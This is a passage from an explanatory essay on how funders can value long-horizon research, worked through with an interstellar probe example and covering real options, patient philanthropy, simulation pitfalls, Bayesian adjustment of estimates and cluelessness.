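Work on the milestone is therefore worth more than twice as much as direct work on the probe, even though only a tenth of each year gained on the milestone carries through to the probe. A dollar spent on the milestone has its effect within 20 years, while the field is small and the research is not yet out of date. The milestone remains the better target unless the share carried through falls below about 4%.

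That leaves less room for error than it seems to, because the engine can become outdated too in the several decades before launch. If engineers would gain a tenth of a year from it today, and its relevance falls by 2% a year for 50 years, the pass-through drops from 10% to 3.7% and the advantage is gone. So the 10% has to be the figure after that loss. To estimate it, an analyst needs to know whether later steps have to wait for this engine or whether several other designs could take its place.

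A milestone may have other benefits. If the engine also makes it cheaper to send satellites to Jupiter, the analyst can value that benefit separately with the standard formula, because it could arrive soon. The funder may also learn from the engine whether the rest of the project is worth paying for.

### Paying for one stage at a time

The formula treats a grant as a single decision, but funders can usually stop funding a project partway through. In *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, Roberts and Weitzman (1981) model projects that a funder can review repeatedly as information comes in. The right to continue or stop later is called a real option, by analogy with financial options, which give their holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell.

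Suppose a test costs $2 million and has a 10% chance of showing that an engine design is promising. If it does, a prototype costs another $50 million and has a 40% chance of producing something worth $200 million. Someone who had to commit to both stages now would pay $52 million for an expected benefit of $8 million. Someone who can stop after a bad test pays $2 million and has a 10% chance of paying another $50 million, so they spend $7 million on average for the same expected benefit. The option to stop turns an average loss of $44 million into an average gain of $1 million.

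Drug companies work this way. *Valuing Pharmaceutical Drug Innovations* (2022) divides drug development into discovery, three phases of trials, application and approval, and weights the cost of each stage by the chance that the drug reaches it. Expensive late trials add little to the expected cost at the start, because most drugs that fail do so before those trials. A drug's value rises with each stage it passes, partly because the company has already paid for that stage and partly because there is one fewer stage at which the drug could fail. The value of the engine project rises in the same way, from $1 million before the test to $30 million after a good result.

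The option loses value if the stages are far apart. If nobody will build the prototype for 40 years, and the test result has a 2% chance of becoming irrelevant each year, there is a 45% chance that the result will still apply by then. The option to build the prototype is then worth about $1.4 million today, less than the test costs, so the funder should run the test later. Someone must also be willing to stop the project in 40 years, when a laboratory full of people may depend on it.

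A funder can learn some things by waiting and others only by having the work done. *Investments of Uncertain Cost* separates two kinds of uncertainty. The first is about how much time, effort and material a project will need, and it goes away only as the work proceeds. The second is about the prices of labour and materials, which change whether or not anyone is working. A funder can learn the future price of computing by waiting, but waiting 60 years won't show how long an engine lasts unless someone tests it.

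### When is it worth paying to find out?

A study is worth something only if its result could change what the funder does. The earlier examples came from medical trials, but the method also applies to the timing of a distant goal.

Suppose the start date for the probe is equally likely to be 20 or 100 years away. With the other inputs unchanged, a dollar of research is worth about $32 in the early case and 41 cents in the late case, or $16 on average. The funder could instead spend its $1 million on something that returns $20 per dollar. That is better on average, so without more information the funder should choose it.

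A study that settled the question would let the funder choose the probe in the early case and the alternative in the late one. The average return would rise from $20 to about $26 per dollar, so it would be worth spending up to about $230,000 of the $1 million on the study.

A study that is right only 80% of the time is worth up to about $120,000. One that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing, because even if the study pointed to the early case, the probe's expected return would be only about $19 and the funder would still choose the alternative. A survey of experts who are slightly better than chance could therefore not be worth paying for, even if its results were interesting.

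The average start date is still 60 years away, but uncertainty about it has raised the value of a dollar from $3.60 to $16. Nearly all of the $16 comes from the early case. Funders of research on a distant goal should therefore usually ask researchers to look for ways success could come unexpectedly soon.

### What does a failure show?

In the box model, a year without success only rules out a slightly lower difficulty. Wu allows two explanations for failure. A materials scientist who can't make a superconductor may have chosen the wrong type of crystal, or the problem may be so hard that even a good choice takes a long time.

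In Wu's model, a person can pay to think of a new approach at any time. Each approach is either sound or flawed, and only effort on a sound one can succeed. Success comes faster if the problem is easy. The person doesn't know which approaches are sound or how hard the problem is.

If the person knew the difficulty, the best plan would be to work on each approach for a fixed amount of time, then move to a new one and never go back. Wu finds that when the difficulty is unknown, the best plan includes returning to approaches the person has already abandoned.

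Suppose that half of all approaches are sound and that the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A year of work on a sound approach succeeds 90% of the time if the problem is easy and 10% if it is hard. The researcher tries approaches A, B and C in turn, for a year each, and all three fail.

| Failures so far | Chance the problem is hard | Chance A is sound | Chance another year on A succeeds | Chance a year on a new approach succeeds |
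|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| A | 63% | 33% | 6.0% | 20% |
| A and B | 75% | 38% | 5.6% | 15% |
| A, B and C | 84% | 41% | 5.3% | 12% |

When B fails, the researcher has more reason to think the problem is hard. That makes A's failure weaker evidence against A, because even a sound approach would probably fail to solve a hard problem in a year. A new approach is still more likely to succeed than A, but its advantage has shrunk from about 14 percentage points to 6. If the new approach costs enough to set up, going back to A is better.

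In Wu's plan, the researcher puts up to a certain amount of effort into the first approach, then up to the same amount into the second. If neither has worked, the researcher divides effort between them up to a higher limit before paying for a third. The limit rises with each new approach.

A long-horizon model should record what a field has tried as well as how much it has spent. If a field has worked on a single design for 50 years, its failures may show only that the design was bad. Failures across 20 different designs, all tried seriously, are much better evidence that the goal is far away, even if the total spending is the same.

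When to give up depends on what "hard" means. If a hard problem merely takes longer to solve, a person in Wu's model who was willing to start never stops looking for new approaches. Repeated failure eventually suggests that all the current approaches are flawed, and work on a flawed approach reveals nothing about the problem's difficulty, so the person becomes more hopeful again. If a hard problem may be impossible, there is a maximum number of approaches worth trying. But the model includes no cost of effort apart from delay and the cost of new ideas, so a funder who pays salaries for decades would have reason to stop much sooner.

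Wu also looks at an investor who pays an entrepreneur with a share of any success. Even when both want success as soon as possible, the entrepreneur tries too few new approaches and spends too long on each. One remedy is to offer a larger share for early success, since approaches started early can still succeed later. But the investor and entrepreneur both become more pessimistic as failures accumulate, which is a reason to offer the entrepreneur a larger share later. The best contract can therefore tolerate or even reward early failure. A similar problem could arise with a long research grant if the laboratory itself has to pay to set up each new approach.

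### Investing now and spending later

A funder who can't find good research today may do more good by investing the money and giving it away much later, an approach called "patient philanthropy". At 5% a year, $1,000 grows to more than $125,000 in a century and about $17 million in two centuries (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris 2020, an interview with the economist Philip Trammell).

Trammell gives other reasons for patience. Later donors will know more, just as we know about germs and bednets, which donors 200 years ago didn't. It is also unlikely that now is the time when money can do the most good. And because most people care more about the near future, influence over the distant future is cheap. For example, he says a hundred-year lease on land costs about 90% as much as owning it outright, so the right to the land from year 100 onwards costs about 10% of the full price.

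Waiting could greatly increase the value of a donation to the probe. Suppose a donor invests the money at 5% a year after inflation and spends it when a launch first becomes possible, in year 60. Each year of waiting makes the sum 5% larger and avoids 2% of relevance loss, which multiplies the donation's value by 1.05 × 1.02, or 1.071. Over 60 years the value grows by a factor of 61, from $3.60 to about $220. At a return of 3%, it would reach $70. Growth in the field's budget and the risk of disruption don't affect the comparison, because they reduce the value of both choices equally.

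Investing is therefore better unless the fund loses more than about 7% of its expected value each year, for example through war, confiscation, bad management or trustees who stop caring about star travel. Compared with the milestone, which is worth $9.50 today, investing is better if the fund loses less than about 5% a year. The case for waiting while success is impossible is strong, but when to spend the money after that is much less clear, because it depends on a small difference between uncertain rates. In the model, the best plan at a 5% return is to stay invested until about 30 years before the window closes, while at 3% it is to spend everything as soon as the window opens.

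Long-lived funds exist. Founders Pledge's *Investing to give* describes how Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to invest for 200 years. In 1990 Boston received $5 million and Philadelphia received $2.3 million, less than half as much.

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, also estimated the value of waiting ten years to give. It multiplied the impact of giving now by three factors: the financial return, the chance that the money still goes to good projects, and the change in how much good the best projects do per dollar. For donors who care about the long term, waiting had on average nine times the impact of giving now, with a 90% range from 0.1 to almost 40 times, and a 70% chance of being better. For donors who want to help the current generation, waiting had on average 2.1 times the impact and a 50% chance of being better.

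The average of nine depends mainly on how much donors will learn in the meantime. Most of the experts Founders Pledge surveyed expected learning to matter more than anything that might make giving less effective, and many saw a real chance of a tenfold improvement, but Founders Pledge says its survey had important limitations. Someone also has to do the research that others learn from. The estimate deliberately leaves out grants that build up people or money for later, which could grow as fast as an investment.

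Waiting also gives donors more flexibility, because they can give invested money next year or in 50 years but can't take back a donation. Founders Pledge suggests that donors could "watch then pounce" by keeping money ready for unusually good opportunities.

Other donors affect the decision too. In *Dynamic Public Good Provision under Time Preference Heterogeneity*, Trammell (2021) considers two funders who want the same thing but discount the future at different rates. In the simplest outcome, the impatient funder pays for everything at first while the patient one only invests, and at some date they switch. The impatient funder has an advantage because it can spend quickly, knowing the patient one will pay for what comes later.

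For example, suppose the impatient funder discounts by 4% a year and the patient one by 1%, and each doubling of a year's spending adds the same benefit. Under Trammell's formulas, the patient funder should wait about 27 years before spending if the two start with equal budgets, and about 72 years if it has only a tenth of the money. This assumes that both have fixed budgets for the goal and would spend them on the same thing. Trammell also finds that if impatient funders have most of the money, a law that forced a small patient funder to spend quickly could be almost as bad for that funder as losing its whole budget.

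*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* argues that money can grow without the donor holding it. If a donor gave $10 billion to poor people now and they invested it at 7% a year, they would have $8.68 trillion by 2126. This is a good reply to someone who wants to delay cash gifts. It applies less well to the probe, because the engineers who will need the money in 60 years can't receive it now, so somebody has to hold it for them.

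### Average the benefits, not the ratios

Because so many inputs are uncertain, analysts often use a simulation. A computer draws a value for each input, calculates a result, repeats this thousands of times and averages the results. The answer can be badly wrong if the analyst averages the wrong quantity.

*Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading* gives the example of a $10,000 project that is equally likely to save 1, 100 or 199 lives. It saves 100 lives on average, so a donor who funds many such projects pays $100 per life. But a simulation that calculates the cost per life for each outcome gets $10,000, $100 and about $50, which average roughly $3,400. The project looks 34 times worse than it is because the case in which it saves only one life contributes most of that average.

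The same mistake could make a funder reject the probe. If the start date is 20 or 100 years away, a dollar of research is worth $32 or 41 cents, respectively, so each dollar of benefit costs about 3 cents or $2.44. Those costs average $1.23, which looks like a loss, although the research returns $16 per dollar on average. If the simulation also includes futures in which nobody ever launches a probe, their benefit is zero and their cost per dollar of benefit is infinite, which makes the average infinite however good the other futures are. Every long-horizon goal has this problem because it has some chance of never being reached.

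Dividing the average benefit by the average cost can also be wrong. The essay's author first recommended this method and later corrected that advice. Suppose saving one life costs $10, $1,000 or $1,990, with equal probability. A donor who commits to funding a single project whatever it costs will pay $1,000 per life on average. But a donor with $6,000 who can repeat the same project will save 600 lives if the cost is $10, and about 203 lives on average across the three possible costs, which is about $30 per life.

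The safest method is to fix the sum of money, calculate how much good it does in each simulated future, and average the results. For the probe, this also matters when modeling other funders' budgets. If the field's budget is equally likely to grow by 1% or 5% a year, it will be about $18 million or $187 million in year 60, with an average of $102 million. An analyst who used this average would understate the expected speed-up from a dollar by a factor of three, because most of that speed-up comes from the future where the field stays small.

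Each simulated future also has to make sense as a whole. If AI makes a launch possible in 20 years, it will probably also change the field's budget, how quickly today's work goes out of date, and the risk of disruption. A simulation that draws each of these separately would include many futures that couldn't happen.

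## What can be done when the probabilities are too uncertain to multiply?

The $3.60 estimate for the probe depends on six uncertain inputs, and an analyst could add more, such as how other funders respond. A more complete model helps if it replaces a guess with something people can measure, but splitting one guess into three only makes the guesswork harder to see.

### Multiplying five guesses

Suppose an estimate is the product of five inputs, and the analyst's best guesses multiply to $1 of benefit per dollar spent. Each input has a 90% chance of being between a tenth of the best guess and ten times the best guess. If all five were ten times the best guess, the project would produce $100,000 of benefit per dollar. That is very unlikely if the errors are independent, because they partly cancel. If they also follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the result is about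 0.6 cents to $172 per dollar.

A range this wide makes it hard to rank projects. If a second project has the same kind of uncertainty and a best guess of $10, there is still a 30% chance that the first project is better. The best guesses would have to differ by a factor of about 1,450 for a funder to be 95% sure which project is better.

The average is also far above the best guess, because the project gains $99 if it is worth 100 times the best guess but loses only 99 cents if it is worth a hundredth. On average, the project is worth $134 per dollar, though there is only a 6% chance that it is worth that much. The best 1% of cases contribute almost 80% of the average, and the best 0.1% contribute about half. A simulation with 1,000 draws would contain only one or two cases that extreme, so two runs of the same model could give very different averages.

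Averaging the benefits over possible futures is still right in principle, but here it makes a project look better the less anyone knows about it. If each of the five inputs is uncertain by a factor of 20 instead of 10, the average rises from $134 to about $4,000, even though the best guesses stay the same. Adding a sixth input with a best guess of 1 and tenfold uncertainty raises the original $134 to $357.

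Accounting for limits on what is possible makes a large difference to the estimate. If no project of this kind could be worth more than $1,000 per dollar, the average falls from $134 to about $38. Many inputs have natural limits. For example, a chance of success can't exceed 100%. If an analyst ignores these limits, impossible outcomes determine the result. Researchers can also reduce the uncertainty by measuring inputs. If they could establish two of the five exactly, the average would fall to $19 and the 90% range would narrow to between 2 cents and $54.

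### Is a rough number better than none?

A funder who pays for the probe instead of bednets acts as if the probe were worth more, even if no one writes down that judgment. Writing down the guesses behind it lets other people find mistakes and see which guesses matter most.

A leading critic of these estimates accepts part of this argument. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky grants that outsiders can check a formula for fairness and consistency. But he thinks a very rough formula leaves out so much of what people know that the loss of accuracy outweighs the gain in transparency. He would rather state his intuition openly and let others argue with it. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for the essay, read it as a practical objection. In his view, maximizing expected value may be the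 right goal, but calculating it explicitly is often too hard, and rules of thumb can come closer to the right answer.

A reader defended explicit probabilities in the comments on Tremlett and Aldred (2026), *Announcing*, which launched an essay contest on these problems. He argued that calculating with best-effort probabilities has a good record in short-term decisions, and that long-term decisions don't differ in principle. They may not, but nobody has a comparable record for forecasts a century ahead.

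### Pulling an estimate towards a prior

Karnofsky's proposal starts from how a beer review site ranks beers. A few excellent reviews aren't enough to show that a beer is better than one with a long record, so the site adds ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average of 3.66 stars. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

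He wants donors to treat cost-effectiveness estimates in the same way. They start with a prior for how much good such projects usually do, then move towards the new estimate by an amount that depends on its reliability:

adjusted estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior

w = variance of prior / (variance of prior + variance of the estimate's error)

Variance, the square of the standard deviation, measures how spread out the possibilities are. Suppose the prior has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the new estimate is 10. If the estimate's error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the adjusted figure is 8. If that standard deviation is 1, the adjusted figure is 5, and if it is 10, the adjusted figure is only about 0.1.

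The method also works on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a funder believes that research projects typically return $1 per dollar, with a 90% range from 10 cents to $10. An analyst multiplies five inputs, each uncertain by a factor of ten, and estimates that a new project returns $1,000. The estimate has five times the variance of the prior, so its weight is one sixth, and the adjusted best guess is about $3.20. A second project is estimated to return only $30, but just one of its inputs is that uncertain. Its estimate gets a weight of one half, and the adjusted best guess is about $5.50. The second project ranks higher, and it still does if the funder compares averages, which are about $9 for the second project and $7 for the first.

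The adjustment also corrects for what decision theorists call the optimizer's curse. In Šimčikas's example, someone weighs ten identical objects on inaccurate scales, and the one that seems heaviest is the one whose weight the scales overstated most. If a funder estimates the value of ten equally good projects, using five guesses for each, the highest estimate will typically be more than 100 times too high.

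Karnofsky argues that cutting an estimate by a fixed percentage isn't enough. Suppose someone claims that an action will do X units of good, and the standard deviation of the error in that claim is also X. With the same prior as before, the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). A claim of 10 units is then adjusted to about 0.1, and a claim of a million to about a millionth. An analyst who instead assumed a 99.99% chance that the million-unit action would do no good would still value it at 100 units.

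Toby Ord replied that he agreed with adjusting towards a prior but not with the shape of Karnofsky's prior, a bell curve that makes extreme successes almost impossible. Suppose that 99% of projects return $1 per dollar and 1% return $1,000. An analyst correctly estimates a return of about $1,000 for half of the exceptional projects, but mistakenly gives the same estimate for 5% of the ordinary ones. A project with that estimate has a 9% chance of being exceptional, so its expected value is about $93. If only one project in a thousand is exceptional, the expected value falls to about $11. Both figures are higher than the $7 average from the bell-curve prior, and which one applies depends on how common exceptional projects are.

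The prior is itself uncertain. David Barry, another reader, took a published estimate of $100 per life saved for treating a parasitic disease and assumed it described one of the best 5% of charities doing this work. If the cost per life saved varies by a factor of ten across the middle 95% of these charities, a typical one spends about $260 per life saved. If it varies by a factor of 10,000, a typical one spends $4,500. A funder of star travel has even less evidence for a prior, because there is no list of finished century-long projects to average. Karnofsky admits he can't give a formal prior for charity, but thinks donors always know something about how much their actions usually achieve.

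More evidence reduces the need for a prior. If four independent analyses each gave $1,000 with the same uncertainty, the adjusted figure would rise from $3.20 to about $22. But four estimates for the probe would probably rest on the same guess about when a launch becomes possible, so they would be far from independent.

### When even the sign is unknown

Karnofsky's method needs an estimate to adjust. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves considers cases where we can't say whether an action's distant effects are good or bad overall.

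Almost every action has large effects that nobody can foresee. Helping an old lady across the road slightly changes when many people get home, and so which children they conceive and everything those children later do. Greaves doesn't think this should stop anyone from helping, because for every story in which helping leads to a future dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does, so the unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation.

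She calls the harder cases "complex cluelessness", where we have specific reasons to expect good distant effects, different reasons to expect bad ones, and no clear way to weigh them. Bednets save children's lives, but they also change the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both for and against a larger population. Outside funding for health care may also make citizens less likely to demand it from their own governments.

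Research on interstellar travel could have this problem too. A fast engine might help people settle other planets and survive a disaster on Earth. But a one-tonne probe at a tenth of the speed of light carries as much energy as roughly 100 million tonnes of TNT, so the same engine might also make a very destructive weapon. These effects won't necessarily cancel out.

Greaves explores the idea that people in this position shouldn't settle on one set of probabilities. They should keep every set that fits the evidence, and calculate an expected value for each. Suppose engine research is worth $10 per dollar on one set and −$5 on another, while a second project is worth $2 on both. She compares three rules:

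- An option is acceptable unless another one is better on every set. Both projects are then acceptable.
- An option is acceptable only if no other is better on any set. Neither project is then acceptable.
- An option is clearly acceptable or unacceptable only if all the sets agree. Here they don't, so there is no definite answer.

She thinks the third rule best explains why these choices feel so uncomfortable. Under the other two, a person could simply pick at random.

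Greaves's essay also gives two good replies to her own argument. The first is that a rational person may just have to choose some probabilities and act on them, in which case there is no special problem. The second is that choosing a degree, having children or going to war involves the same mix of reasons, yet most people accept that such decisions are partly arbitrary. Someone who gives up on bednets because of cluelessness, but not on choosing a career, needs to explain the difference. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues instead that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

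### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, adds that many important outcomes have never occurred to us. An analyst can put them all in a category called "everything else", but then has to estimate how good or bad they are overall. The outcomes we know about are a poor guide to the rest, because we don't discover outcomes at random. Engineers who want to build starships, for example, may think of more reasons for starships than against them.

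DiGiovanni represents this ignorance with many sets of probabilities, and counts one option as better only if it has a higher expected value under every set. He concludes that when we count all effects on everyone, however distant, we aren't justified in preferring any action to another. He thinks people can still make good judgments about local goals with familiar causes, and that they have moral reasons to act that don't depend on total consequences, such as honesty and compassion.

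One response is to assume that unknown effects cancel out, since we don't know which way they point. DiGiovanni (2026) objects in *Cluelessness* that discovering a new danger should change what we expect of the effects still undiscovered, so we can't keep treating them as perfectly balanced. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill doubt that any reasonable set of probabilities is vague enough to undermine the case for protecting the distant future. This disagreement is hard to settle because it concerns how vague a belief can be before it becomes unreasonable.

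The contest that Tremlett and Aldred announced invited people to refute DiGiovanni's argument or propose a way to live with it. According to Will Aldred's *Results* (2026), it drew 76 essays, but the three judges didn't award the extra prize of up to $50,000 for a breakthrough. DiGiovanni was one of the judges, so the lack of an award is limited evidence that his argument is sound.

One winning essay claimed that someone who accepts his framework can still rule out some options. Suppose a third project is worth −$5 on the first set of probabilities and $10 on the second, the reverse of engine research. The safe project worth $2 is then best on neither set, and it is worse than tossing a coin between the other two, which has an expected value of $2.50 on both sets. But one judge gave little weight to options that are best on only one set, since they may look terrible on another.

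Another winner wanted degrees of preference instead of a simple yes or no. The essay gave an example of a formula:

degree of preference = difference between the midpoints / sum of the half-widths

The value of engine research ranges from −$5 to $10, so its midpoint is $2.50 and its half-width is $7.50. The safe project is worth exactly $2. The formula divides the $0.50 difference between the midpoint and the safe project's value by the half-width, which gives about 0.07, a very slight preference for the engine. A judge objected that nobody knows where such ranges end. If the lower end were −$7 instead of −$5, the preference would reverse.

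### How likely would success have to be?

An analyst can use break-even analysis instead of guessing the most uncertain input. This means calculating what the input would have to be for the project to match a known alternative, then asking whether that value is believable.

The probe's funder could instead spend the money on something that returns $20 per dollar. The $3.60 estimate assumes a 60-year wait and a 50% chance of a launch in the century after that. The estimate is proportional to that chance, so to match the alternative, the chance would have to be 50% × 20/3.60, or about 280%, which is impossible. The funder therefore doesn't need to estimate the probe's chance of success. The next table repeats the calculation for other dates.

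| First possible launch | Chance of a launch needed to match the alternative |
|---|---|
| 20 years from now | 32% |
| 30 years from now | 54% |
| 40 years from now | 93% |
| 60 years from now | impossible |

The funder can now ask engineers whether a launch could happen within about 30 years, which is easier to discuss than the exact value of a dollar spent. If they say no, the other uncertainties hardly matter.

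Break-even analysis works only if the analyst can fix the other inputs. If an earlier launch were worth $100 billion a year instead of $10 billion, the chance needed with a 60-year wait would be about 28%, and the funder would again have to guess. The method is also little help when the required chance is tiny. The earlier comparison of bednets with preventing extinction gave required chances as small as 1 in 800 billion, and nobody can say whether a project's chance is above or below that.

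### Other ways to choose

Giving a range instead of a single number shows how little the analyst knows, but it makes projects harder to rank. The five-guess project has a 90% range from 0.6 cents to $172, which would overlap with almost any other project's range. The ends of the range are guesses too. A funder still has to choose, and may use the middle of the range without saying so.

Another approach is to look for a project that does reasonably well in many scenarios. This requires a definition of "reasonably well" but no probabilities. The next table compares direct work on the probe with work on the engine milestone, assuming that a year gained on the engine always brings the launch forward by a tenth of a year.

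| First possible launch | Direct work on the probe | Work on the engine |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years from now | $32 | $12 |
| 60 years from now | $3.60 | $9.50 |
| 100 years from now | 41 cents | $7.80 |

A funder who wants the best worst case should choose the engine, which is never worth less than $7.80. A funder who wants to minimize regret, the most they could lose by choosing wrongly, should choose direct work. It can be worth at most about $7 less than the engine, while the engine can be worth $20 less than direct work. If the three dates are equally likely, direct work is also worth more on average, about $12 against $10, so choosing the engine for its better worst case gives up some expected benefit. The funder has to decide whether improving the worst case matters more than minimizing regret.

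A funder can also compare only projects with similar time horizons. Two engine projects for the same probe depend on the same launch date, budget growth and risk of disruption, so errors in those guesses affect both equally. In the five-guess example, a project whose best guess was ten times higher than another's had a 30% chance of being worse. If the two projects share four of the five inputs, that chance falls to 12%. But such a ranking doesn't show how to divide money between star travel and malaria, so someone has to decide that another way, for example by setting a fixed share for long-range work.

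A related idea called bracketing would also let us choose between time horizons, by ignoring effects whose overall direction we can't judge. DiGiovanni says people who accept bracketing should arguably favour near-term causes. One difficulty is that bednets may be good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and different versions of bracketing treat those people differently.

Finally, a funder can pay for general capacity, such as training scientists, building laboratories or improving measurement tools. These are useful under many assumptions about the future, and Ord expected them to lose less value over time than specific research. But the funder gives up control over how the capacity is eventually used, and may never find out whether the grant helped. Greaves's problem also applies to general capacity, because the same laboratory could work on a vaccine or a weapon.

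### What a report should state

Funders often see only the final figure. For a long-horizon goal, an honest report would also state at least the following, shown here for the probe:

- **Start date.** Nobody can launch the probe for 60 years, because the remaining work will cost at least $1.6 billion.
- **Chance of never.** There is a 50% chance of a launch in the following century. The report should also say how much of the other 50% is the chance that nobody ever launches the probe. This would hardly change the estimate, but a reader should know how likely complete failure is.
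- **Growth of later budgets.** The field's spending grows by 3% a year.
- **Discount rate.** The benefit of an earlier launch grows as fast as the analyst discounts it. If it didn't grow and the rate were 3%, a dollar would be worth only about 40 cents.
- **The input that decides the result.** This is the start date. A dollar is worth $18 if a launch is possible in 30 years and 41 cents if it takes 100.

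The report should say which of these figures come from data and which are guesses. It should also state how many projects the funder compared before choosing this one, since the best of 50 rough estimates is more likely to be an overestimate than the best of two. Šimčikas recommends building several different models and comparing their results, which can reveal errors that changing the inputs of a single model would miss. If the probe's estimated benefit per dollar is $3.60 in one model and 4 cents in another, the report should give both figures and explain which assumption causes the difference.
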